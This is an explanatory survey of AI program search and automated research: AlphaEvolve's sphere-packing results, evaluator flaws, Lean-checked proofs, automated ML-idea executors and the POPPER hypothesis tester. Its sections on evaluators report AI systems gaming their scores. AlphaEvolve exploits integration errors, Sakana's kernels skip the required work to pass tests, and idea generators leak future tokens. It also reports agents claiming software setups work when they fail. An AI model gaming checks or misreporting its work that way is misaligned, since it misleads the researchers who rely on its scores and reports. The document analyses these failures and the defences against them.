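Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used this method to look for mathematical objects, such as large sets of points with no three in a line. It evolved a short Python function that generated the objects, rather than altering the objects directly. Highly structured objects often have short descriptions as code, so a search over short programs can avoid many of the unstructured, mediocre objects where a direct search gets stuck.

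*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to about 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve a whole file of hundreds of lines with only thousands of samples. It can also spend hours evaluating one program, while FunSearch needed a score within about 20 minutes.

The user supplies a scoring function and a simple first program, and marks the blocks of code that the model may change. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

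1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the user has provided.
3. A language model proposes replacements for particular lines of the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and returns one or more scores.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database.

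The database keeps a varied set of programs as well as the top scorers, because a search that follows only the current leader can miss better ideas elsewhere. The scoring function is outside the editable blocks, so the model cannot rewrite it. A search over machine-learning ideas, covered in the next section, also used frozen evaluation code. Freezing an evaluator leaves any existing faults in place.

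For most of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an object rather than write one down directly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that a call to a language model is slow, but the search program it produces can try millions of candidates by itself within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. Each new program starts from the best object found so far, and its score is the quality of the best object it reaches.

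### 593 spheres in 11 dimensions

The *kissing number* of a space is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. It is 6 in the plane, where the spheres are circles, and 12 in three dimensions. Nobody knows the exact value in 11 dimensions. Before AlphaEvolve, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres.

One valid arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the kissing number is at least 593. AlphaEvolve searched for one by placing the centres of 593 spheres at distance 2 from the origin. Each pair of centres separated by a distance d of less than 2 added a penalty of 2 − d, and AlphaEvolve tried to minimise the total. This score measured how far an arrangement was from being valid. A verdict of valid or invalid could not have guided the search, because almost every arrangement is invalid.

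A penalty of zero should mean that no spheres overlap, but computers usually store numbers to only about 16 significant digits. A distance of 2 − 10⁻¹⁷ is stored as exactly 2, so two spheres could overlap by that amount and incur no penalty. The final claim therefore needed a different check.

For that check, AlphaEvolve produced a set C of 593 points with whole-number coordinates. The points do not have to be at the same distance from the origin. The evaluator checks two things:

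- the origin is not in C;
- the smallest distance between two points of C is at least as large as the greatest distance of any point from the origin.

Novikov and colleagues prove that any set meeting both conditions gives a valid arrangement. Take two different points x and y, and write |x| for the distance of x from the origin and x·y for the inner product. The second condition implies that |x − y|² is at least as large as both |x|² and |y|². Then

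2 x·y = |x|² + |y|² − |x − y|² ≤ min(|x|², |y|²) ≤ |x| |y|

Dividing by 2|x||y| shows that the cosine of the angle between x and y is at most 1/2, so the angle is at least 60 degrees. We now slide each point along its line from the origin until it is at distance 2 from the origin. Two points exactly 60 degrees apart then form an equilateral triangle with the origin, so the distance between them is 2. If the angle is larger, they are further apart. In either case, unit spheres centred on them do not overlap.

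In three dimensions, for example, the check accepts the 12 points that have one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1, such as (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Each has squared length 2, and the smallest squared distance between any two is also 2, so the kissing number is at least 12. The check also needs the condition that excludes the origin. The origin is at squared distance 2 from all 12 points, so adding it would give 13 points that still meet the distance condition, although 13 spheres cannot all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping.

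For the 593 points, the evaluator has to check 175,528 pairs. Squared distances between points with whole-number coordinates are whole numbers, so a computer can calculate and compare them without rounding. A pass is therefore a proof of the lower bound. In Bayes' rule, the probability that a false claim passes is zero, so neither the number of failed attempts nor the way the model found the points weakens the result. The remaining auxiliary assumption is that the checking code works. Novikov and colleagues published this short code with the points, so anyone can run it or write another version.

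A failure shows much less, because it rules out only the set of points that the evaluator checked. Another set of 594 points might pass no matter how many fail, so proving an upper bound on the kissing number needs a different kind of argument.

### From 593 to 604

The best known lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions had been 582 for about 40 years. Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in work first posted in 2022, searching only highly symmetric arrangements. In HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, he said the bound was still quite weak and predicted it could go well beyond 600.

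AlphaEvolve's record of 593 spheres stood for about a year. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe EinsteinArena, a website where different people's AI agents work on the same open problems. The agents can see the evaluator's code, the best solutions and each other's notes. Several agents gradually reduced the overlap in an arrangement of 594 spheres. One of them, KawaiiCorgi, replaced the score with an approximation that was easier to optimise, and cut the remaining error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰.

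An error of 10⁻⁵⁰ does not prove that the arrangement is valid. KawaiiCorgi found that most of the inner products between points were extremely close to small whole numbers, such as −2, 0 and 1, and adjusted the points to make those values exact. This produced a valid arrangement. The same technique then gave arrangements of up to 600 spheres, all sharing a core of 496, and a search in a larger algebraic family reached 604.

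Bianchi and colleagues had to repair their own evaluator after the launch because the problem needed more precision than standard arithmetic provides. They raised the calculation's precision to 80 digits and used exact arithmetic for submissions in whole numbers.

The record table in Cohn and Li (2024), *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*, which they revised in September 2026, gives a lower bound of 604 and an upper bound of 868. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres is no longer the best known, but the result is still correct, since a space with room for 604 spheres has room for 593.

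### Results on 67 problems

In their first report, Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then published a fuller account of 67 problems, some of them already solved. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short of it in others.

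| Problem | Value wanted | Best in the literature | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Low | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | High | 0.901564 | 0.961 |
| Difference bases | Low | 2.6571 | 2.6390, after the researchers supplied code for a known construction |
| Uncertainty principle | Low | 0.3102 | 0.3216 |
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality | High | 1.5675, the exact answer | 1.5080, or about 1.533 with hints |

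Matching a known answer is weaker evidence of discovery than improving on one, because the language model may have seen the answer in training. In a test on the Hausdorff–Young inequality, where a bell-shaped Gaussian curve is optimal, AlphaEvolve proposed the Gaussian immediately or within two rounds. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the model recognising the inequality. An evaluator scores only the proposed answer, so the score can't be used to distinguish recall from discovery.

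The scores also don't show how much people contributed. In one problem about sets in a finite plane with q² points, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that were smaller than the whole plane by a multiple of q log q. The researchers then told it that the difference could be about q^(3/2), without explaining how, and it found such sets. AlphaEvolve always did much better with a user who was an expert on the problem.

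Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less. Other users may take longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions.

### High scores without solutions

Some of that effort went into closing loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited faults in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. In the first problem they attempted, the goal was to find a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself never becomes too small. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlaps by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of places. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a wildly irregular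 function for which errors in the estimate produced impossibly high scores.

The researchers could tell these scores were impossible because mathematicians had already proved that the true value cannot exceed 0.411. An error that left the score below that limit would have been much harder to notice.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with a fixed step width. The overlap of such a function with its shifted copies changes linearly with the shift between multiples of the step width, so its lowest value must occur at one of those multiples. An evaluator can therefore find the lowest value exactly by calculating the overlap at each multiple. The restriction excludes some functions that might have been better, but a high score then has to come from the function itself.

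Other faults came from checking a condition at only some points. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere, and the evaluator checks it at every multiple of 0.01. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at all those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes even though it is negative for half of all x. A mathematician would be unlikely to propose such a function by accident, but a search that keeps whatever scores well can drift towards one without anyone intending it.

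A flaw in the evaluator that few candidates exploit matters more as the number of candidates grows. If one candidate in a thousand exploits it, a search over 1,000 independent candidates has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one that does. That candidate is likely to get the top score, because the limits on valid solutions don't apply to it. The search then uses it as a parent, and its descendants exploit the same flaw.

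An exact evaluator prevents this but can be slow. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. A fast evaluator can still guide the search if an exact one checks the final result.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The Japanese company Sakana AI applied program search to software for graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system that translates operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into *CUDA kernels*, small programs for Nvidia's processors. The system then optimises the kernels over many rounds and combines ideas from the best ones. Sakana announced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's own.

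For a claim of this kind to be true, the new kernel must give the same results as the original operation and take less time. An evaluator can check the results only on a sample of inputs, and it tests the speed by timing the kernel on a particular machine. Neither test is a proof, unlike the check on the 593 points.

Outsiders found the problem by reading and running the published kernels. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of them and found that the system had cheated the evaluation. A fault in the evaluator let some kernels pass the correctness test without doing the required calculation. Skipping the calculation also made these kernels finish very quickly, which produced the large speedups.

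Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had promised a speedup. This single measurement does not provide a corrected average for the whole collection, but it was enough to show that the headline figure was unreliable. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle error in Sakana's code.

Sakana accepted the criticism. Its statement, reprinted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, describes the episode as *reward hacking*, meaning that the system got a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The company had also found that its system could exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, strengthened the code that tested and timed the kernels, and said it would revise the paper. Fixing the evaluator did not validate the original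 speedups, which still had to be measured again.

The benchmark, KernelBench, needed repairs too. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* improved the tasks and made the correctness tests more robust. It also lists common forms of reward hacking. In some, the submitted program gets the right answer from an existing library, so the claim to have written a faster kernel is false. Testing on more inputs would not catch this, because the fault is in how the program produced its output.

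The update also includes guidance on checking whether a claimed speed is plausible. Hardware sets a limit on speed, much like the 0.411 ceiling in the overlap problem. For example, if a calculation has to read 8 gigabytes from memory and the processor can read 2,000 gigabytes a second, it needs at least 4 milliseconds. A reported time of 0.1 milliseconds must be wrong, even if the program passes the correctness test. This check catches only extreme cases and would usually miss a false speedup of 20 per cent.

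Another safeguard is to hide part of the evaluation from the system. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied thousands of attempts by three leading models to optimise GPU kernels and algorithms, and held back a set of realistic tasks that the agents could not use during optimisation. If an agent's visible score rises while its score on the hidden tasks stays flat or falls, the improvement probably comes from exploiting the visible evaluator. This works only if the hidden tests do not share that evaluator's fault. If both had used Sakana's original correctness test, an incorrect kernel could have passed both.

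AlphaEvolve has also optimised kernels, including some that Google uses to train its models, so kernel optimisation alone does not explain what went wrong at Sakana. Daily use tests a kernel more rigorously than any benchmark, because other software depends on the kernel's output.

### Proofs checked by Lean

Many mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, and no number of runs can check them all. One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional space where each coordinate takes p values and p is a prime number. AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked well for many primes. The researchers wanted to claim that, for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, it has at most

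p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. Deep Think, another Google DeepMind system, derived a formula for the size and a proof. The formula agreed with the actual sizes for several primes, which supported the proof but did not settle the matter. A third system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into the language of Lean.

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core program, the *kernel* (unrelated to CUDA kernels), checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It rejects a proof with a gap, even if the surrounding text is persuasive.

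The method did not work in four dimensions. The proof for AlphaEvolve's construction involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The mathematicians therefore checked the argument by hand.

Proof assistants have since handled much harder results. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) describes a Lean proof that two known lattices, one in 8 dimensions and one in 24, are the densest packings of equal spheres. This is a claim about every packing, so no search for better packings could have proved it. Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators found the original proofs, and Math, Inc.'s system Gauss helped to formalise them.

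In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a Lean-checked proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with at most three terms each. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible choices. The hypothesis held that, for some fixed δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every such formula in a number of steps proportional to 2^(δn). Refuting it requires showing that, for every δ > 0, some algorithm can solve them all within that bound.

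A program evaluator could have timed a new algorithm on formulas with 100 or 1,000 variables, but the hypothesis is about what happens as n grows without limit. An algorithm might be fast at every size tested and slow down at larger ones. An algorithm could also refute the hypothesis but be useless in practice, if its advantage appears only at enormous sizes. The Lean proof settles the theoretical question, but the algorithm still has to be run to test whether it is useful in practice.

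Because Lean has checked the proof, nobody has to look for mistakes in each step, but a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what was intended. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, makes this point about an earlier set of OpenAI results, adding that a certificate moves trust from the model to Lean's kernel.

Suppose someone formalized the kissing problem in Lean but forgot to exclude the origin from the definition of a valid set of points. Lean would accept a proof that a valid set of 13 points exists in three dimensions. Every step of the proof would be correct, but it would be wrong to call such a set an arrangement of 13 spheres.

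For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a reader has to check the definitions of a formula, an algorithm and a step. If a single step could include unlimited work, even exhaustive search would count as fast and the theorem would be trivial. The reader also has to check that the algorithm must solve every formula, not just most of them, and that the proof uses no extra axiom that assumes the result. These definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, but only someone who knows what complexity theorists mean by the hypothesis can judge them.

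Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A separate proof written for human readers makes it much less likely that the hypothesis was mistranslated into Lean, because its author starts from the ordinary meaning of the hypothesis rather than from OpenAI's Lean file.

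## Machine-learning research ideas before and after execution

Lean can check a proof, but researchers can rarely prove that one way of training a language model works better than another. They have to write the code, train a model with the new method and compare it with a model trained with the baseline, the method they hope to improve on. This can take weeks, so people often judge ideas from a written proposal alone.

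### The same ideas scored twice

In an earlier experiment by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, expert reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the model's ideas also led to better research by having 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. The model's ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

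Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours coding, running experiments and writing a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews, also without knowing the ideas' sources. The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after execution.

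| Score | Human ideas | Change | Model ideas | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The model ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. On the overall score, the model ideas went from 0.79 points ahead before execution to 0.56 points behind afterward, a swing of 1.35 points. The final deficit is not statistically significant when each idea counts once (p = 0.175). It is significant when each review counts as an independent observation, but the reviews are not independent because each project received four or five. The experiment therefore shows that the model ideas lost their lead, but leaves open whether the human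 ideas were better.

Poor execution does not seem to explain why the model ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 and 6.42) and for code quality (3.58 each), although researchers worked longer on the human ideas, 113 hours on average against 94. For six model ideas, researchers replaced the planned human evaluations with automatic ones to save time and money. A reviewer had praised one of these proposals for its planned study with native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished project complained that it had no human evaluation. But the model ideas' scores still fell significantly further when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

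The main difference was what the reviewers looked at. Before execution, they often wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked. Afterwards they could see, for example, that an elaborate method for empathetic replies did little better than a prompt that asked for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons with stronger methods, unusual metrics and heavy computing requirements. A careful reader could have spotted some of these problems in the proposals, but reviewers rarely mentioned them before execution.

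Scores before execution correlated only weakly with scores afterwards in most cases, and for the excitement scores of model-generated ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a similar problem in a blind comparison of 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge that saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs.

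All the ideas in the 43-person experiment were for new ways to prompt language models, and were designed to be feasible within three months. The results may not apply to ideas that involve training large models, or to ideas generated by today's much stronger models. Of the 66 people who started a project, 23 did not finish, 22 for personal reasons and one because the idea they received was too vague to carry out.

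### An automated executor

Testing takes people about 100 hours per idea, so having them test hundreds of ideas and feed the results back to a model would be impractical. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore built a system that implements and runs ideas automatically, which they describe in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They tried it on two tasks, each with working baseline code and a numerical score.

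The pre-training task was to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, on web text until it reached a validation loss of 3.28, as quickly as possible. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. At a loss of 3.28, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27, on a geometric average. During the search, every run lasted 25 minutes, so an idea that trained slowly could not hold up the others. Each run's score was 1 divided by its final loss.

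The post-training task was to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model at mathematics within a fixed time. The baseline used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and training makes the above-average answers more likely. The score was the model's highest accuracy on validation problems during training.

The executor has three parts:

- The *implementer* gives a language model the idea and the baseline code, and requests ten candidate code changes in parallel. If a change cannot be applied to the baseline files, the model sees the error log and can revise the change up to twice. The implementer passes on the first one that applies.
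- The *scheduler* collects the new code, checks what hardware it needs and waits for free processors.
- The *worker* runs the experiment and uploads the scores and logs. If the code crashes, the worker stops.

The ten candidates and two revisions guard against changes that do not fit the baseline files, but the executor does not try to repair code that crashes during training. It also does not check that the code does what the idea describes. A later section covers code that runs but tests something else.

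### Leaked future tokens

Si and colleagues fixed the evaluation settings in advance. For the post-training task, they also put the validation code in a separate file that the executor could not change. The pre-training task needed a further safeguard, because an idea could get a false score there without changing the evaluation code.

A language model is supposed to predict each token from the ones before it. For speed, software usually feeds in a whole passage and predicts every position at once, with a mask that prevents each prediction from using later tokens. Several times during development, the models generating research ideas proposed changes to attention that let information from later tokens through. The network could then use some information about the tokens it was supposed to predict, so its loss fell even though it had not become better at predicting text.

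The researchers closed this loophole with an evaluation function that predicts one token at a time, giving the network only the preceding tokens. A network that had learned during training to depend on leaked later tokens should now get a worse score. This evaluation is slower, but each run needs it only once, for the final validation.

### Failed runs and failed ideas

Si and colleagues asked several models for 50 ideas per task and counted how many produced a result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas, 84 per cent produced a result on the post-training task and 90 per cent on the pre-training task. Claude Opus 4.5 also had high completion rates, while GPT-5 completed significantly fewer of its own ideas. When GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's ideas, the completion rates fell to 42 per cent on post-training and 78 per cent on pre-training.

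On the post-training task, 42 of Sonnet's 50 ideas ran when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 21 ran when GPT-5 did. So Sonnet wrote working code for at least 21 of the 29 ideas that GPT-5 could not get to run. Treating GPT-5's failed runs as failed ideas would have meant rejecting all 29 without learning whether any of them improved training. A crash is mostly evidence about the implementer. It is also some evidence that the idea is complicated, since complicated changes crash more often, but a complicated idea is not necessarily a bad one.

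A low score from a completed run can also be misleading. Sonnet proposed giving answers a bonus for being different from the others in their group, which is close to a method in a recently published paper. The run reached 19.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.0 per cent for the baseline. According to Sonnet's description of the code, even wrong answers could earn the bonus. Normally, if all the answers in a group are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. With the bonus, the model learns to prefer the most unusual wrong answer. This may explain the low score, and a bonus for correct answers only might have worked better. The run is good evidence against this version of the idea but weak evidence against the general approach.

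Earlier agents had serious difficulty writing the code. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 agents on implementing extensions of existing AI research. The best succeeded about 33 per cent of the time, and none reached 44 per cent even with human-written hints.

The executor also had the advantage of starting from baseline code that already ran. Most of its crashes came from complicated changes or from ideas that needed software packages it did not have. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can set up the software themselves. It gave four agents, built on models from 2025, the code of 44 recent research projects and a machine with two graphics processors but no machine-learning software.

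In 80 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the agent, the installed software could detect a graphics processor. But the project's own code ran on one graphics processor in only 42 to 49 per cent of cases, and on both in at most 37.5 per cent. One project, Sapiens, needed a package called mmcv, which two agents installed and could import, but training also required a missing compiled component. Each agent spent more than ten minutes and installed over 11 gigabytes of software without fixing this.

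Agents also said capabilities were ready that then failed the test. Three of the four did this 14 to 20 times each, mostly because they had relied on installation logs instead of running the code. The fourth did it only four times, partly because it often left a field blank when unsure. A researcher who trusts such a report may blame a later crash on the idea.

### Searching with the results

Si and colleagues used the executor to guide an evolutionary search. Unlike AlphaEvolve, which edits programs directly, this search evolves written ideas and implements each one from the same baseline code. It works as follows:

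1. A model proposes a first batch of ideas, 50 for post-training or 80 for pre-training, and the executor runs them.
2. For the next batch, half the ideas are *exploitation*. The model sees earlier ideas that beat the baseline and writes variants that combine their strengths.
3. The other half are *exploration*. The model sees a random sample of earlier ideas, good and bad, and has to propose something completely different.
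4. The executor runs the new batch and adds the ideas and scores to the record.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, with a growing share of exploitation, until there have been ten batches.

| | Post-training accuracy | Pre-training time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The best post-training result came from Sonnet in the third batch. Sonnet replaced the GRPO objective with a simpler one that compared each answer with its group's average but left out two of GRPO's corrections, importance reweighting and clipping. It then tuned settings such as the learning rate. The human result of 68.8 per cent is the best entry from students on a Stanford course who had the same task as an assignment.

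Opus found the best pre-training recipe in the last batch. The recipe combined several changes to the network with tuned settings and an average of the model's weights from different points in training. It cut the baseline time by 45 per cent, but the best human entry on the public leaderboard in December 2025 was more than nine times as fast as Opus's recipe.

In a comparison on the pre-training task, GPT-5 found better ideas over three batches of search, using feedback from earlier runs, than when it proposed the same number of ideas without feedback. But GPT-5 and Sonnet soon stopped improving, and only Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

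AI-generated ideas have not obviously accelerated progress on the public leaderboards so far. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined records for seven optimisation problems, including this pre-training task. Language models had contributed to two of them, but the rate of improvement did not clearly change for any of the seven.

### What a validation score supports

The reported result is the same validation accuracy that was used to choose the search's best idea. This tends to overstate how good the idea is, because the top score among hundreds is likely to be partly due to luck.

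The size of this effect depends on the number of validation problems. The published scores are all multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which would fit a set of 500. On a set that size, if 500 ideas all had a true accuracy of 48 per cent and their errors were independent, the best would score about 55 per cent by chance. Luck could not produce 69.4 per cent, so the improvement over the baseline is real. But the lead over the best student would be only three problems, which is far too small to show that the search did better.

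Testing on new problems would correct for this luck, but it would not show that the recipe works in other setups. Si and colleagues report that the simpler objective beat GRPO "in this particular experiment setup". The simpler objective leaves out corrections that matter most when training reuses answers from an older version of the model, so whether they are needed may depend on the setup. The learning rate was also tuned for one model and one time limit.

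The result supports the claim that this recipe trains this model to higher accuracy than the baseline in the same time. Showing that the simpler objective is generally better would require runs on other models, datasets and time limits, preferably with several random seeds and with GRPO tuned just as carefully. Si and colleagues did not test this, and they acknowledge that their best ideas may not carry over to larger models or other data.

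### Why reinforcement learning raised only the average

Si and colleagues also tried to train a model to propose better ideas. They used GRPO again, this time on Qwen3-30B, the model that proposed the ideas. For the post-training task, the model wrote 256 ideas at each step and the executor ran them all. Each idea's reward was the accuracy it achieved, or zero if its code failed.

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 steps, but the highest reward in each batch fluctuated without a clear upward trend. The pre-training task showed the same pattern.

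Even the final average was well below the unchanged baseline's score of 0.480, because failed runs counted as zero. If every idea that ran had merely matched the baseline, increasing the share that ran from 53 to 71 per cent would have raised the average from 0.253 to 0.343 without any idea improving. The actual ideas varied in quality, but the example shows how much a model can raise its average just by avoiding crashes.

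The training method also favours safe ideas, although one excellent idea is usually worth more to research than many mediocre ones. For example, if a safe idea always runs and scores 0.50, and a bold one has a 20 per cent chance of running and then scores 0.60, the bold idea averages only 0.12, so training steers the model towards the safe one. But among 20 different bold ideas, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will run and score 0.60.

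The model increasingly proposed safe ideas. On the pre-training task, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch were versions of two simple changes: replacing one standard normalisation layer with another, or averaging the model's weights over time. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The model's reasoning before each idea also got shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning crashed more often, probably because they were more complicated, so in discouraging crashes, training also discouraged long reasoning.

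Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer outputs, penalising ideas that resembled earlier ones, and showing the model results from previous batches. None of these changes gave clear gains in the early steps, and the researchers stopped the attempts there. A more reliable implementer might help more, since fewer good but complicated ideas would then score zero.

### Research without a score

Both of these tasks had a score to improve, but many research questions, such as how a neural network represents time, have none. An agent can still run experiments on such a question, though it has no score for judging which findings matter. Du and Chung (2026) studied this problem in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* using Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and write papers for one another.

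Du and Chung took three papers from a leading machine-learning conference and gave the agents each paper's main question and experimental materials, but not its findings. The agents had no web access. Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items and counted an item as rediscovered if the agents' final report contained a similar finding with evidence. Station rediscovered 62.7 per cent of the items on average. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 rediscovered 15.4 per cent with the same amount of experiment time, and versions of another system, AI Scientist-v2, rediscovered between 14.4 and 20.6 per cent.

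GPT-5.5 did the grading, and a blinded expert largely agreed with its grades. The models may have seen some of the papers in training, especially the oldest, from 2025. But Station recovered 75.8 per cent of that paper's findings, while AI Scientist-v2, running on the same models, recovered at most 19.2 per cent, so memory alone cannot explain the difference.

That paper examined whether a network trained to play a box-pushing game makes internal plans. Station's agents were good at finding signals inside the network that predicted its future moves. They were less successful at altering those signals to see whether the moves changed, which is the stronger test because a signal can predict a move without causing it.

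Du and Chung connect this with the *streetlight effect*, the tendency to study what is easy to study. Station had two features intended to counter it. A supervisor agent kept the other agents on a chosen direction for a minimum period, and each agent periodically had to review its own work as an outside expert would. Without these features, the share of findings recovered on the planning task fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent. Du and Chung removed both together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

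The agents still had poor judgement about what was worth studying. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave 75 per cent of them only 1 or 2 out of 5. Most dealt with minor details, from which researchers would have learned little about how the network plans. Running the experiments could not have revealed this, because an experiment can be valid even if the question it addresses is trivial.

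Station did better on a question about *subliminal learning*, in which one language model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. For example, a preference for cats can be passed on through lists of numbers. The agents found that this worked less well when the second model's trainable add-on was very large, and that the trait depended mostly on a few changes in the early layers. When they trained only those layers, a large add-on that had previously failed to pick up the preference succeeded. Other researchers had independently reported the first two findings, but training only the early layers to fix the problem appears to be new.

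### Research tasks at OpenAI

The models in the executor study date from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help.

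| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Part of the overall rise could come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to give agents.

People still decide much of what the agents work on. OpenAI has announced that it met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports OpenAI's view that humans are still central to AI development.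 The completion rates are also weak evidence of the quality of the ideas, because an agent that correctly finds that an idea does not work has still completed its task.

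## Testing hypotheses against data with error control: POPPER

Suppose an AI system claims that the gene GRAP2 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. Unlike the training recipes, this claim has no score to improve. An agent can look for evidence in existing datasets, but it can analyse them in so many ways that even a false claim will probably pass some test. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system in which agents choose and run a series of tests while a statistical rule limits how often a false claim is accepted.

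### From a claim to a p-value

POPPER tries to refute the claim's *null hypothesis*, which says that the effect does not exist. For GRAP2, the null hypothesis is that the gene does not regulate interleukin-2. Each round has four steps:

1. A *design agent* works out something measurable that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, such as that the activity of the two genes is uncorrelated across the body's tissues. It sees the column names and an example row of each data table, but not the rest of the data.
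2. A *relevance checker*, which is another call to a language model, scores from 0.1 to 1 how strongly the proposed test bears on the claim. In the published runs, proposals that scored 0.8 went ahead and those that scored 0.6 did not.
3. An *execution agent* writes and runs Python code for the test, repairs any errors and returns a p-value.
4. POPPER combines this p-value with those from earlier rounds. If the combined evidence against the null hypothesis is strong enough, POPPER accepts the claim and stops. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed maximum.

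If POPPER reaches the maximum without enough evidence, its instructions require it to report the claim as "False". This label means only that the tests did not support the claim. A true claim would get the same label if the data were too sparse to show the effect.

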